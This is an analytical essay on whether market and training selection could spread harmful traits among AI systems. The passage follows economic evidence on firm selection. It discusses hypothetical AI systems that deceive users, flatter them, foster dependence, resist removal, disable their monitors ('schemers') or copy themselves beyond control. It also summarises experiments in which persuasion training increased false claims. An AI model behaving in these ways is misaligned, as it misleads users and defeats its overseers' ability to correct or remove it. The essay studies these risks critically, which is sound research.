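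American records show closures more clearly. Decker and colleagues used about 2 million yearly observations of manufacturing plants from 1981 to 2010 to test whether a plant's productivity in one year predicted its employment growth over the next. They calculated growth as the change in employment divided by average employment across the two years. A plant that shrinks from 50 workers to 40 therefore has a growth rate of −22 percent, and one that closes has a rate of −200 percent, so the results include closures as well as changes in size at surviving plants.

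More productive plants did grow faster. *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe* (Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues, 2025) puts the comparable American estimate for the 2000s at 0.08, so employment at a plant 50 percent more productive than its industry's average grew about 3 percentage points a year faster. This may be consistent with the weak effect that Dosi and colleagues found, because a plant that becomes more efficient may sell more at once and hire over the following year. But even if a type of plant could keep such a lead, it would need about 140 years to grow from 1 percent of an industry to half, and most leads fade much sooner.

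Firms' response to their own productivity has also weakened. In high-tech manufacturing it rose during the 1980s and 1990s and then fell. Among young high-tech firms, the response after 2000 was only about half its 1990s peak in manufacturing, and about two thirds of its peak across the whole economy. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that firms hired and fired less even though the productivity shocks they faced had become more varied. They inferred that something was making it harder or less attractive for firms to adjust, and found suggestive evidence that this had held back productivity across the economy.

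Retail trade shows that selection can still transform an industry. Single-store firms accounted for half of American retail sales and employment in 1977 and a third in 2007. Decker and colleagues attribute almost all of this shift to the growth of large national chains, whose stores were about 35 percent more productive. The same shift would occur if multi-store firms grew 2.3 percent a year faster than single-store firms for thirty years. This is fast compared with the earlier calculations, but it still took a generation.

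Similar changes have occurred in Europe. Biondi and colleagues studied firms with at least 20 employees in 19 countries, mostly between 2000 and 2020. They measured job reallocation, the average percentage change in firms' employment in a year, counting rises and falls alike. It fell in every country, by 21 percent on average, compared with 24 percent in the United States between 2000 and 2019. In most countries employment also became less responsive to productivity, although the trend was statistically clear in only about half of them. Unlike in the United States, productivity itself became less volatile. In German manufacturing, employment's weaker response to productivity explained about 40 percent of the fall in reallocation.

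German records include the prices and quantities of individual products, so Biondi and colleagues could use them to examine why firms responded less. Firms that became more productive increasingly raised their markups, the ratio of price to marginal cost, and the more productive firms tended to use methods that needed less labor. The weaker response seemed to come from these two patterns rather than from the cost of hiring and firing.

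When a firm's costs fall, it may maximize profit by earning more on each unit instead of cutting its price to take customers from its rivals. If it has little competition, it may not need to grow. Selection between firms would then weaken even though each firm was as good at maximizing profit as before. The studies of growth are therefore evidence about how fast selection works, and only indirectly about whether Friedman described the surviving firms correctly.

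### Do the survivors maximize profit?

A firm's survival shows that it covered its costs or that somebody covered them for it. As we saw with the only shop in a town, a firm can survive at a wide range of prices. To find out whether it charges the most profitable one, an economist must know what else the owner could have done and how much those alternatives would have earned. Comparing survivors with failures doesn't answer the question either, because the survivors may only have made smaller mistakes.

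One approach is to look for profitable practices that firms have neglected. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen arranged telephone interviews with plant managers at more than 700 medium-sized firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. According to Syverson, the interviewers scored each firm on 18 practices, such as how it monitored production and promoted people, without telling the managers. When different interviewers called the same firm, their scores had a correlation of 0.73.

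Firms with higher management scores were more productive, grew faster and were more likely to survive. Being three quarters of the way up the ranking, rather than a quarter, was associated with 3.2 to 7.5 percent higher productivity. Scores were higher where competition was stronger, and lower where the founder's eldest son had inherited the job of running the firm. These results fit the selection argument, which predicts that bad management lasts longest where firms have few rivals. But successful firms may have more time and money for good management, and competition may improve productivity in other ways.

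An experiment can settle which came first. *Does Management Matter?* (2013) reports one in which Bloom and colleagues gave free advice to large textile firms in India. Consultants examined every plant in the study for a month, then spent four more months in randomly chosen plants, helping managers adopt practices such as regular machine maintenance, defect records and stock control. In the first year, productivity in those plants rose by 17 percent compared with the others. Within three years, the firms that received the full program had also opened more plants.

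None of these practices was new or secret, and the firms had been surviving without them. Bloom and colleagues thought the main reason was lack of information: owners had not heard of some practices and doubted that others would raise profits. Competition had not removed the badly managed firms because better-managed ones could not easily expand. Bloom and colleagues attributed this to limits on the time of the better firms' managers.

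The advice was free to the firms because researchers paid for it. A firm that had to hire the consultants itself, and take its managers away from other work, might reasonably have decided against it, since higher productivity does not always mean higher profit. But this defense of maximization holds only if the owners had some idea of what the practices were worth, and many apparently did not. The sample was also only 17 firms, from one industry in one country.

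*Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) reports that when the researchers returned in 2017, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, though they were still better managed and performed better than the comparison plants. Managers said the practices were lost mainly because colleagues had left and directors lacked time. This suggests something closer to forgetting, although an economist could take the losses as evidence that some practices had not been worth keeping. Forgetting is bad for selection, because a market can spread a good practice only if firms hold on to it. Alchian had also relied on firms imitating each other, which hardly happened here even after nine years. Many practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firm, but few had clearly spread to other firms.

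Economists can also test whether firms maximize profit by estimating how customers respond to prices, calculating the most profitable price, and comparing it with what firms charge. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow did this in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), using sales records from 73 chains of food stores, drugstores and general retailers. Within a chain, customers were much more sensitive to price in some places than in others. A profit-maximizing chain should charge more where customers are less sensitive, yet most chains charged nearly the same prices everywhere. They estimated that the median chain gave up $16 million of profit a year by doing so.

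DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that a chain's average price was much closer to what they would expect from a profit-maximizing firm. Chains whose customers were less sensitive to price charged more, roughly as the theory predicts. The same firms did not look like maximizers when DellaVigna and Gentzkow compared stores within a chain.

A chain of two shops shows how such a rule can last. Suppose each shop has a unit cost of 40, and demand is 100 minus the price in one town and 120 minus the price in the other. The best prices are 70 and 80, which together earn 2,500 before rent. The best single price is 75, which earns 2,450. Both prices are then wrong by 5, but the chain loses only 2 percent of its profit. A chain whose stores are a third more productive than its rivals' can easily afford that. The growth of the chains after 1977 may therefore have spread uniform pricing along with efficient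 stores, much as the chain in the earlier example grew because of a discount despite its poor pricing rule.

People in the industry most often attributed uniform prices to managers' inertia and to concern for the brand. Concern for the brand could make uniform pricing profitable, because customers who discover that they pay more than people in the next town may feel cheated and shop elsewhere. A chain that sets local prices must also pay somebody to work out thousands of them. If these costs came to more than $16 million a year, the median chain would earn more by keeping prices uniform. But this defense requires a separate estimate of the costs, because otherwise the same argument could justify any price.

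Even a chain with a good reason for uniform prices will respond to local changes differently from the independent shops in the simple theory. Suppose demand in the first town falls to 90 minus the price. An independent shop there should cut its price from 70 to 65. The chain's best single price falls from 75 to 72.50, so customers in that town get half the reduction the theory predicts. Customers in the other town also pay less, although nothing there has changed.

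## Do deployed AI systems meet the conditions of the argument?

An efficient chain can spread a poor pricing rule, because every store it opens uses the rule. Some researchers fear that worse traits could spread similarly among AI systems. If companies and consumers keep the systems that suit them and drop the rest, the remaining systems may behave as if they wanted to stay in use, even if none has survival as a goal.

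Suppose two programs that answer customers' letters are equally good and cost the same. One stores its records in a standard format, and 5 percent of its users switch to something else every month. The other uses a format that no other program can read, which makes switching harder, so only 2 percent leave each month. If each starts with 1,000 users and gains no new ones, after three years the first has 158 left and the second has 483. In Alchian's terms, the market has adopted the incompatible format, even though neither program has goals and the designer may have picked the format by accident.

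The systems that worry these researchers are more flexible than this. Most run on large language models, which produce text using billions of numbers called weights. A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights until its answers score well, then deploys it, usually with the weights fixed. An AI agent is a system that uses a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, such as sending emails or writing and running programs.

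### Behavior that keeps a system in use

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI systems meet the three conditions for selection: they vary, new ones resemble old ones because developers reuse code and data, and some spread more widely than others. He concluded that competition among companies and armed forces would favor "selfish" systems, meaning those whose behavior helps to spread their own information, often at the expense of others. A system can be selfish in this sense without intending to be, like the lancet liver fluke, which drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where cattle will eat it.

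Hendrycks argued that a business is more likely to keep an AI that is built into its daily operations than one that is easy to switch off. He also imagined one company telling its AI agents never to break the law, and another telling them not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options, so he expected them to do better as long as the fines did not exceed the profits.

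He thought that competition had already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and later language models acquired abilities that their developers had not predicted. This history shows that developers gave up some understanding for better performance. It is weaker evidence that they would accept deceptive systems, because customers have more reason to object to deception than to systems that are hard to understand.

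Hendrycks wrote that selection is certain once the basic conditions hold, and only its intensity is in question. But the conditions also don't determine whether a trait will become more common. He relied on an equation by George Price, which can separate the effect of selection from that of changes between one version and the next. Suppose half of all AI agents are hard to remove. Over a few months, their number grows by 20 percent while the number of other agents stays the same. Selection raises the hard-to-remove share from 50 to 54.5 percent. If developers then fix the problem in one in ten of these agents, the share falls to 49.1 percent, so the trait ends up less common than it was at the start even though selection favored it.

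Hendrycks used the word "selfish" broadly. He applied it to an AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless, and to one so charming that its users would object to losing it. In an appendix he added that selfishness need not involve seeking power or preserving oneself. If the word is used this broadly, it is almost true by definition that selection favors selfish systems. The danger depends on the further claim that the behavior that spreads best will include deceiving people and escaping their control. He supported that claim with stories and comparisons with animals and companies, and did not measure how such traits affect the spread of real systems.

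Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, focused on processes that tend to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out the steps, more than on the traits of any one system. For example, when a group walks to a restaurant, different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will usually catch up. Persuading one person not to go may be harder than persuading the whole group.

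In Critch's main story, companies buy software that does their managers' work, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another until they no longer need people, and they eventually use up resources that people need to live. In a second version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the automated companies, which had stopped using banks in the first story. All three stories end the same way because competition keeps rewarding faster production. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, wrote in a comment posted as tkgilbert that people's roles and the structure of the market can explain such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms. Satz and Ferejohn had made a similar point about firms under strong competition.

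Critch's stories illustrate the idea but are not evidence for it, since he chose the endings. Competition alone would not lead to those endings. A company whose software faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as quickly, trade with the same partners and spend its profits on things people want. Critch's companies stop serving people because their real objectives came out of training and are too opaque for boards and regulators to check. He also accepted that some of these processes are good, and that companies in some industries have competed to raise safety standards.

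Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that people could gradually lose influence over the economy and other important social systems through current trends and incentives alone, without a sudden advance in AI or any openly hostile system. If selection plays a part, it acts mainly on the companies and institutions that use AI, and the AI systems themselves may do exactly what their users ask.

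*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress while people are losing influence. The assumption matters because people who lose their jobs can still vote, strike and stop buying things, at least for a while. We cannot infer from the conditions for selection whether they would do so in time, because that is a political question.

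### Selection during training

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris applied the idea of selection to the training of a single model. They asked which "cognitive patterns" would gain influence over its behavior. A cognitive pattern is whatever inside the model leads it to choose one action over another. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The patterns that produce this behavior are therefore more likely to guide the model once it is in use.

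Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that could succeed. A "fitness-seeker" pursues a high score, or influence after deployment, for its own sake. A "schemer" pursues influence as a means to another long-term goal. A "kludge" is a collection of narrower aims that happened to score well, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes the particular tests in use.

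If one way of behaving scores best in training, all three kinds of model will behave that way, just as the three shops with different reasons for their price all charged 70. Training could therefore produce behavior that keeps a model in use whether or not the model has that goal, and the developer could not tell from its scores which kind of model it was. The three may behave very differently when conditions change. A schemer might disable the systems that monitor it once it had the chance, while a kludge would be unlikely to pursue such an unfamiliar strategy competently.

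Mallen thinks the theory is useful for predicting AI motivations in the short to medium term, but he acknowledges that it leaves out a lot. A model may change its motivations by reflecting on them, and he thinks this reflection might turn out to be their main cause. He also expects motivations to change after deployment, as AI systems get better at remembering and at communicating with one another.

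*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats training as development rather than selection, because training repeatedly adjusts a single model. On this view, selection acts on whole trained models and their descendants, which people copy, modify, deploy or abandon. In Alchian's terms, training is adaptation, and a customer's choice between two finished models is adoption. Mallen and Shlegeris can still compare patterns within a model, but their conclusions should not be read as conclusions about which models survive in the market.

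Training favors whatever the scoring method rewards, while the market favors whatever customers keep paying for. If training never involves replacement, there is no particular reason to expect it to make a model hard to replace. A model may still be hard to replace by accident, and customers may then keep it longer.

Developers can link market selection to training. Suppose a developer notices that some conversations bring users back the next day, and trains its next model to produce more like them. Behavior that once kept a model in use by accident then becomes a target of training. The developer may never have asked whether users came back because the model had helped them or because they had come to depend on it.

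### Does it matter that people do the choosing?

The main published objection to Hendrycks is *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They accept that AI development can meet his three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, and many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders wanted them that way. They accuse Hendrycks of establishing selection in a broad sense, which includes breeding, and then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild.

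Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems meet this test, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, because their traits depend on what the breeders want. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

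Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection. He argued that people under competitive pressure choose the AI systems that keep them competitive, which may not be the ones they would ideally want. A company that prefers cautious AI agents may have to buy reckless ones if its rivals do. For this reason, he saw little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich replied that competition can also make a technology safer. Flying became safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers cared about safety and governments regulated it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious failures in the airline's security and contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich made a similar case for nuclear power.

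These examples depend on people being able to see the harm, and everyone heard about Lockerbie. Users get no such warning from a program that makes them slightly more dependent on it every month, and they may take their dependence as a sign that the program is good. Darwin wrote that a human breeder "can act only on external and visible characters". People choosing AI systems will tend to remove the faults they notice, but they may favor faults they mistake for merits.

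Boudry and Friederich considered the related problem that developers do not understand how their models work. They pointed out that plant breeders did not understand genetics either. Breeders' crops sometimes turned out poisonous, as potatoes often did, but ignorance did not make their selection blind in the way that favors selfishness. This is a good reply if the system behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it, which is true of a potato but may not be true of an AI agent.

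They agreed that a system that already wanted to survive might hide this from its developers, but objected that starting with such a system assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. This is a fair criticism of the argument from deliberate deception, but the as-if version avoids it because a system can pass a test by luck. Suppose ten variants of an agent misbehave in use, and the developer's tests catch and remove nine of them. The tenth passes without hiding anything, because the tests happened not to include the situations that set it off.

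*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers a different reason for doubt. It argues that because users select AI for being useful to them, AI should become submissive and "sycophantic", telling people what they want to hear. The danger would then be that it confirms unhealthy or unrealistic beliefs, rather than that it seeks to dominate. Hendrycks had also predicted sycophancy, and he listed appearing useful among the traits that help a system spread. The two accounts disagree about whether selection would also favor systems that seek power or resist being switched off. A preference for flattery gives little reason to expect that it would.

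In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommended that people keep complete and centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems.

Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought its closeness had been exaggerated. *Reply to Boudry* (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. That argument is about when to act and does not show that uncontrolled evolution is near. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) asked for a measurable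 way to tell when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls.

In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry finds it strange that people neglect the evolutionary route to dangerous AI in favor of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives an intelligent system a reason to preserve itself. He considers the assumptions behind that argument contested, but says nobody doubts that Darwinian selection can produce selfish creatures.

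Control is also a matter of degree. A developer decides which models to train and release, but has much less control over which instructions users write and share with one another, or over what people do with a model whose weights they can download and modify. The same system may therefore be in a breeder scenario in one respect and closer to an ecosystem in another.

### What is being selected?

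To say that a trait helps an AI system survive, we need to know what survives. The possible units of selection include the following:

| Unit | What varies | What people copy | What decides survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's weights | The behavior of separately trained or modified models | The file, exactly | Whether a developer or user keeps running it |
| A model line | Successive models from one developer | Training data, methods, sometimes weights | What the developer chooses to build on |
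| A prompt or agent configuration | Instructions, tools and stored memories | Text and settings | Whether users keep it and share it |
| A product | Features, price and the model inside it | Designs, often from rivals | Users and revenue |
| A company | Methods, priorities and staff | Routines and successful ideas | Revenue and investors |

A prompt is the written instruction a model receives. Developers can copy a model's behavior by distillation, in which they train a new model to reproduce an older one's answers.

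A feature that helps one unit survive may not help another. In the example of the two programs, the awkward record format keeps the product in use. If its maker replaces the language model inside it, the product survives without the old model. The format never gave that model an advantage over other models, so the product's survival is not evidence that the market favors models that are hard to remove.

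Different units of selection also face different tests. *Task Ecologies* treats a trained model as the organism and its results on benchmark tasks as its fitness. If developers choose which models to build on by these results, selection among models favors whatever raises test scores. It doesn't favor behavior that keeps users attached unless the tests happen to reward it.

Selection also needs enough variants to choose from. A popular chatbot may hold millions of conversations, but if they all use the same weights, they count as one variant. Businesses choose among a handful of leading models, so they accept whatever other traits come with the abilities they want. If the model that writes the best programs also tends to flatter people, flattery will spread along with it, just as a poor pricing rule can spread with a chain's discount. With so few models, the link between programming ability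 and flattery may be due to chance.

Prompts and agent configurations vary far more, because writing one can take minutes. Suppose 10,000 online shops each write their own instructions for a sales agent, and the owners copy whichever instructions bring in the most revenue. Instructions that happen to make orders harder to cancel could become common even if no owner knows why they work. The imitating firms in Vega-Redondo's model reached the competitive output in much the same way. But anybody can read a prompt, so a shop or a regulator that looks for such instructions can remove them far more easily than a disposition encoded in a model's weights.

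Applied to AI companies, the argument is the same as for other firms and has the same difficulties. A developer whose model loses money can continue for years if investors support it, and a developer with a profitable model may spend the profit on a different kind of model. Market success therefore does not automatically lead to more models derived from the successful one.

### Do traits last long enough to spread?

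Winter argued that selection works only if a successful rule persists. Rules persist more reliably in a model's fixed weights than in a firm. The Indian textile plants dropped about half of their new practices, partly because colleagues left, whereas a stored copy of the weights doesn't change. Each copy also preserves dispositions that nothing has yet triggered, like a shop's unused rule for what to do if costs fall. The model's behavior can still change, though, because it also depends on the prompt, the tools and the user.

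The competition can change before selection has much effect. Suppose a more capable model takes the lead every seven weeks, and a variant's use grows 10 percent faster each week than its rivals' use. By the share equation, the variant needs about 48 weeks to rise from 1 to 50 percent of the market, and it reaches only about 2 percent in seven weeks. To reach 50 percent in seven weeks, its use would have to grow 93 percent faster than its rivals' every week.

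Some users will stay with a model after it loses the lead, because it is cheaper or because they have built software around it. But a trait that gives a small advantage against today's rivals may give none against the models that arrive in two months, and a much more capable newcomer can attract users whatever its other traits are.

Hendrycks argued that rapid change does not prevent selection, because selection depends on the number of generations and each version still resembles the one before. He thought AI generations might eventually take minutes. Prompts may already change that quickly, but training and testing a large model takes far longer. Selection for a particular trait also requires that trait to carry over from one version to the next, which overall resemblance does not guarantee.

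A trait that users favor can still die out if too few replacement models inherit it. Suppose developers replace every model every seven weeks, and the user base of models with a certain trait grows by 10 percent a week relative to that of other models. If 90 percent of their replacements inherit the trait, and no other model acquires it, the trait's share of users rises from 1 percent to more than half after nine replacements, or 63 weeks, and eventually levels off at about 79 percent. If only half of the replacements inherit the trait, it dies out. Under these assumptions, the trait persists only if more than about 51 percent of replacements inherit it.

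Developers can also copy traits from one line of models to another. Boudry and Friederich think that such "horizontal" copying makes AI evolution less Darwinian, because it mixes the lines of descent. It can also separate traits that used to spread together. If a rival copies a model's programming skill but not its flattery, the skill no longer helps the flattery spread. But if the rival copies the flattery because users seem to like it, the flattery spreads faster than it would have through the original model alone. The effect depends on what developers think made the model successful, and they can be wrong about this, like the newcomer who could not tell which pricing rule produced a price of 70.

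Distillation has the same problem. Two models can give the same answers to every question in the training data but behave differently elsewhere. The copy may therefore lose a trait nobody meant to remove, or follow a different rule from the original in situations the data do not cover.

AI systems can also pass on what they have learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this Lamarckian evolution and distinguishes it from Darwinian selection among existing models or agents. An agent that discovers how to keep a customer might store the method in a file that later agents read. The method could spread even if no one changed any weights or retired the agents that lacked it. An observer who saw only that more agents were using the method could not tell whether agents had learned it or users had dropped agents that lacked it. Similarly, an economist who sees only an average price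 cannot tell learning from selection.

### What happens when a developer retires a model?

Retirement takes a model out of service, which is the closest equivalent to a firm closing. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, normally announce the date in advance and recommend a replacement, usually one of their own newer models. The developer therefore influences which model users move to. In November 2025, Anthropic also promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

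A preserved model has survived in one sense, and it might count as surviving under Hendrycks's definition, which concerns the spread of information. But a file that nobody runs affects nothing unless the developer puts it back into service, so preserving it gives its traits no advantage over other models' traits. Preservation might matter to a system that had the goal of continuing to exist, but the as-if argument does not assume such a system.

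Whether a retired model's traits persist depends on how the developer makes the next one. If the developer starts from the old weights, many traits may carry over. If it trains new weights on the old model's answers, or on the same users' ratings, a trait that users liked can reappear even though none of the old weights are reused. If it changes the data and the scoring to remove the trait, the trait may disappear when the old model is retired.

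A trait can also keep a model in service longer without being passed on to its successors. When users protest a model's retirement, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the developer may keep the model available for longer. But the same protests may convince the developer that users had become too attached, and lead it to train the next model to discourage attachment.

All this assumes that a developer can end a model's use when it wants to. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would become much more dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power and money without human supervision. Copies that people failed to find and delete would leave more descendants, so selection would directly favor the traits that had protected them. But sufficiently intelligent systems could plan their own successors, and their aims would then matter more than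 which traits had happened to survive.

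## What have experiments and deployments shown about selection among AI systems?

No known study has isolated the effect of market selection on AI systems in commercial use. The closest evidence comes from simulated markets, from tournaments in which researchers copied the most successful agents, and from the history of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI withdrew, restored and finally retired. In all of these, success seems to make some behavior more common or keep it around longer, but this can happen for several reasons. Four questions help to tell them apart:

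- Was there selection among systems, or did somebody train a single system? Selection is the better description if some systems disappeared or multiplied because of their results, and if the same change does not occur when researchers remove systems at random.
- Did the favored behavior help a system stay in use, or did it only score well? It helped if systems that behaved this way lasted longer, or left more copies, than otherwise similar systems.
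- Would the behavior adjust in new conditions? As with the three shops that all charged 70, researchers can find out by changing the conditions, as long as they look before any more selection or training takes place.
- Could a goal learned in training explain the behavior instead? This is more likely if the behavior was there before selection began, or if the system changes it on learning that something else would serve the goal better.

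### Training one model to win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over an audience and found that most of them also became less truthful. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same product, and twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini with a different biography for each, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. They did the same with campaign statements for simulated voters and with posts about news stories for simulated social media users.

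They matched each trained model against its untrained original on 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories, and used GPT-4o to look for false or misleading claims. With text feedback, the results were:

| Task and model | Contests the trained model won | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
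| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Some of the increases were large in relative terms, but all were small in absolute terms. Qwen's false posts on social media almost tripled, from about 17 in 1,024 to 49. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. These figures come from different training methods, and the rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. Populist language in campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behavior on social media also became more common.

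Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. The side effects depended more on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misleading pitches and populism still increased on average. Election disinformation did not increase, and encouragement of harmful behavior became slightly less common.

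El and Zou selected among messages and used the winners to change one model's weights, which is adaptation in Alchian's terms. Nothing in their experiment corresponds to a firm closing. Winning more contests would help a model persist only if customers then kept using it, and El and Zou did not test whether they would.

It is also unclear whether the false claims helped win any contests. Llama became more popular on social media while making fewer false claims, and Qwen made more misleading sales pitches while winning just over half its contests. Comparing true and false pitches by the same model would show which customers preferred. If they did not prefer the false ones, the dishonesty was a side effect of training, and market selection would not favor it.

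El and Zou's written instruction to stay truthful was not enough to prevent the change. But a model that exaggerates out of habit may write the same pitches as one that wants to make sales. To distinguish them, researchers could tell the model that its next customers check every claim and reject sellers who exaggerate. A model that wants sales should become more careful at once, while one with only the habit would keep exaggerating.

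### Copying the agents that do well

Researchers can observe selection among systems only in a population where some of them fail. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, created one with a game about giving. Each of twelve agents starts with 10 units of a resource. In every round the agents pair off, and one member of each pair decides how much to give the other, which receives twice that amount. All the agents grow rich if all are generous, but each does better by keeping its own units while others give. Agents learn how generous their partner has recently been, so they can refuse to help selfish ones.

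Vallinder and Hughes ran ten generations of AI agents, five times with each of three models. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents went on to the next generation, joined by six new agents that read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own strategies. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in the three runs that happened to start with the most generous agents, but not in the other two. With GPT-4o it declined in all five runs, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash it rose in several and then collapsed.

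Every agent in a run used the same model, so selection was among written strategies. But selection may have caused little of the change. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. They could not rule out that this bias drove the results. Suppose one generation gives away 50 percent on average, its survivors give 51 percent, and the new agents revise the survivors' advice and give 55 percent. With equal numbers of survivors and new agents, the average rises to 53 percent. If the researchers had picked the survivors at random, the survivors would have given about 50 percent and the new agents, adding the same four points, about 54, so the average would still have risen to about 52.

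Vallinder and Hughes also told the agents that the best half would survive. Some of the agents' behavior may have come from reasoning about how to survive, which makes the experiment a poor test of selection without intention. In another version, agents could spend resources to punish one another. Claude's populations did better with this option and Gemini's did worse. But these populations started afresh under the new rule, so we can't tell whether strategies that had succeeded under the old rule would have adjusted.

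Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put different models into the same population to play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. In the main tournaments, the 24 players were two copies each of a Gemini model, an OpenAI model and ten simple programs, such as one that repeats its opponent's last move. Each tournament had five phases, and types that scored above the average in one phase generally gained copies in the next.

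With the newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, the outcome depended on how long matches lasted. When each match had a 10 percent chance of ending after every round, both models cooperated in more than 85 percent of their moves. GPT-4o mini grew from two copies to three, and Gemini stayed at two. When the chance was 75 percent, few matches lasted more than two rounds, so defecting carried little risk of retaliation. Gemini cooperated in only 2 percent of its moves and grew from two copies to 16, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96 percent and had disappeared by the third phase.

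This experiment involved selection among systems, and Gemini's readiness to defect helped it persist. Gemini also adjusted to the new conditions because its prompt gave the chance that the match would end. All its copies were the same model, so selection favored an existing ability to adjust rather than creating one. The prompt also told the agents to maximize their score, so the experiment is not evidence that Gemini had a goal of increasing its number of copies. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, starting with two copies of each type, so luck may have affected which types grew.

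Population size can affect which model selection favors as much as the models' behavior does. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes a game in which group members risk a loss unless their contributions reach a target. When the population was a single group, selection favored Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least, because it kept more than the others. Groups then reached the target less often than if the models had been picked at random. Schaffer's spiteful firms had the same kind of advantage over the few rivals they hurt. In populations of at least seven or eight agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best unless the risk was low. The winner could also change when the researchers removed one of the other models.

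In a real market, users do much of the copying. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who each choose a model and a general attitude for their assistant and tend to imitate more successful users. With moderate selection and some random changes, the population kept fluctuating around a typical mixture of these combinations and never settled on one.

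### Letting agents go bankrupt

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, came closest to testing Alchian's argument, which they cite. Each run had 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. The agents answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, errors cost nothing, but agents paid 1 for every token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) they wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and a new agent replaced it. Claude wrote the new agent's prompt by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

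Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version without money, in which they removed two agents at random each round and had Claude vary the prompts of randomly chosen agents. They ran each version ten times:

| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
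| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy also rose in the neutral version, though not by a statistically significant amount. Claude may tend to write more thorough instructions whenever it varies a prompt, so about half of the improvement in the market that punished errors could have occurred without selection. The market that charged for tokens gives stronger evidence of selection, because accuracy fell to 10 percent there even though rewriting alone seemed, if anything, to raise it.

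The payments explain most of this. Where errors cost 500, an agent must answer 80 percent of the questions correctly to break even. At the initial accuracy of 37 percent, it loses an average of 215 a round and goes bankrupt in about five rounds. Where tokens cost money, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens. The average agent still used 160 in the last round, so it was losing 60 a round and drawing down its starting balance. Agents that paid for tokens could survive for some time, and pass on their prompts, by losing money more slowly than their rivals.

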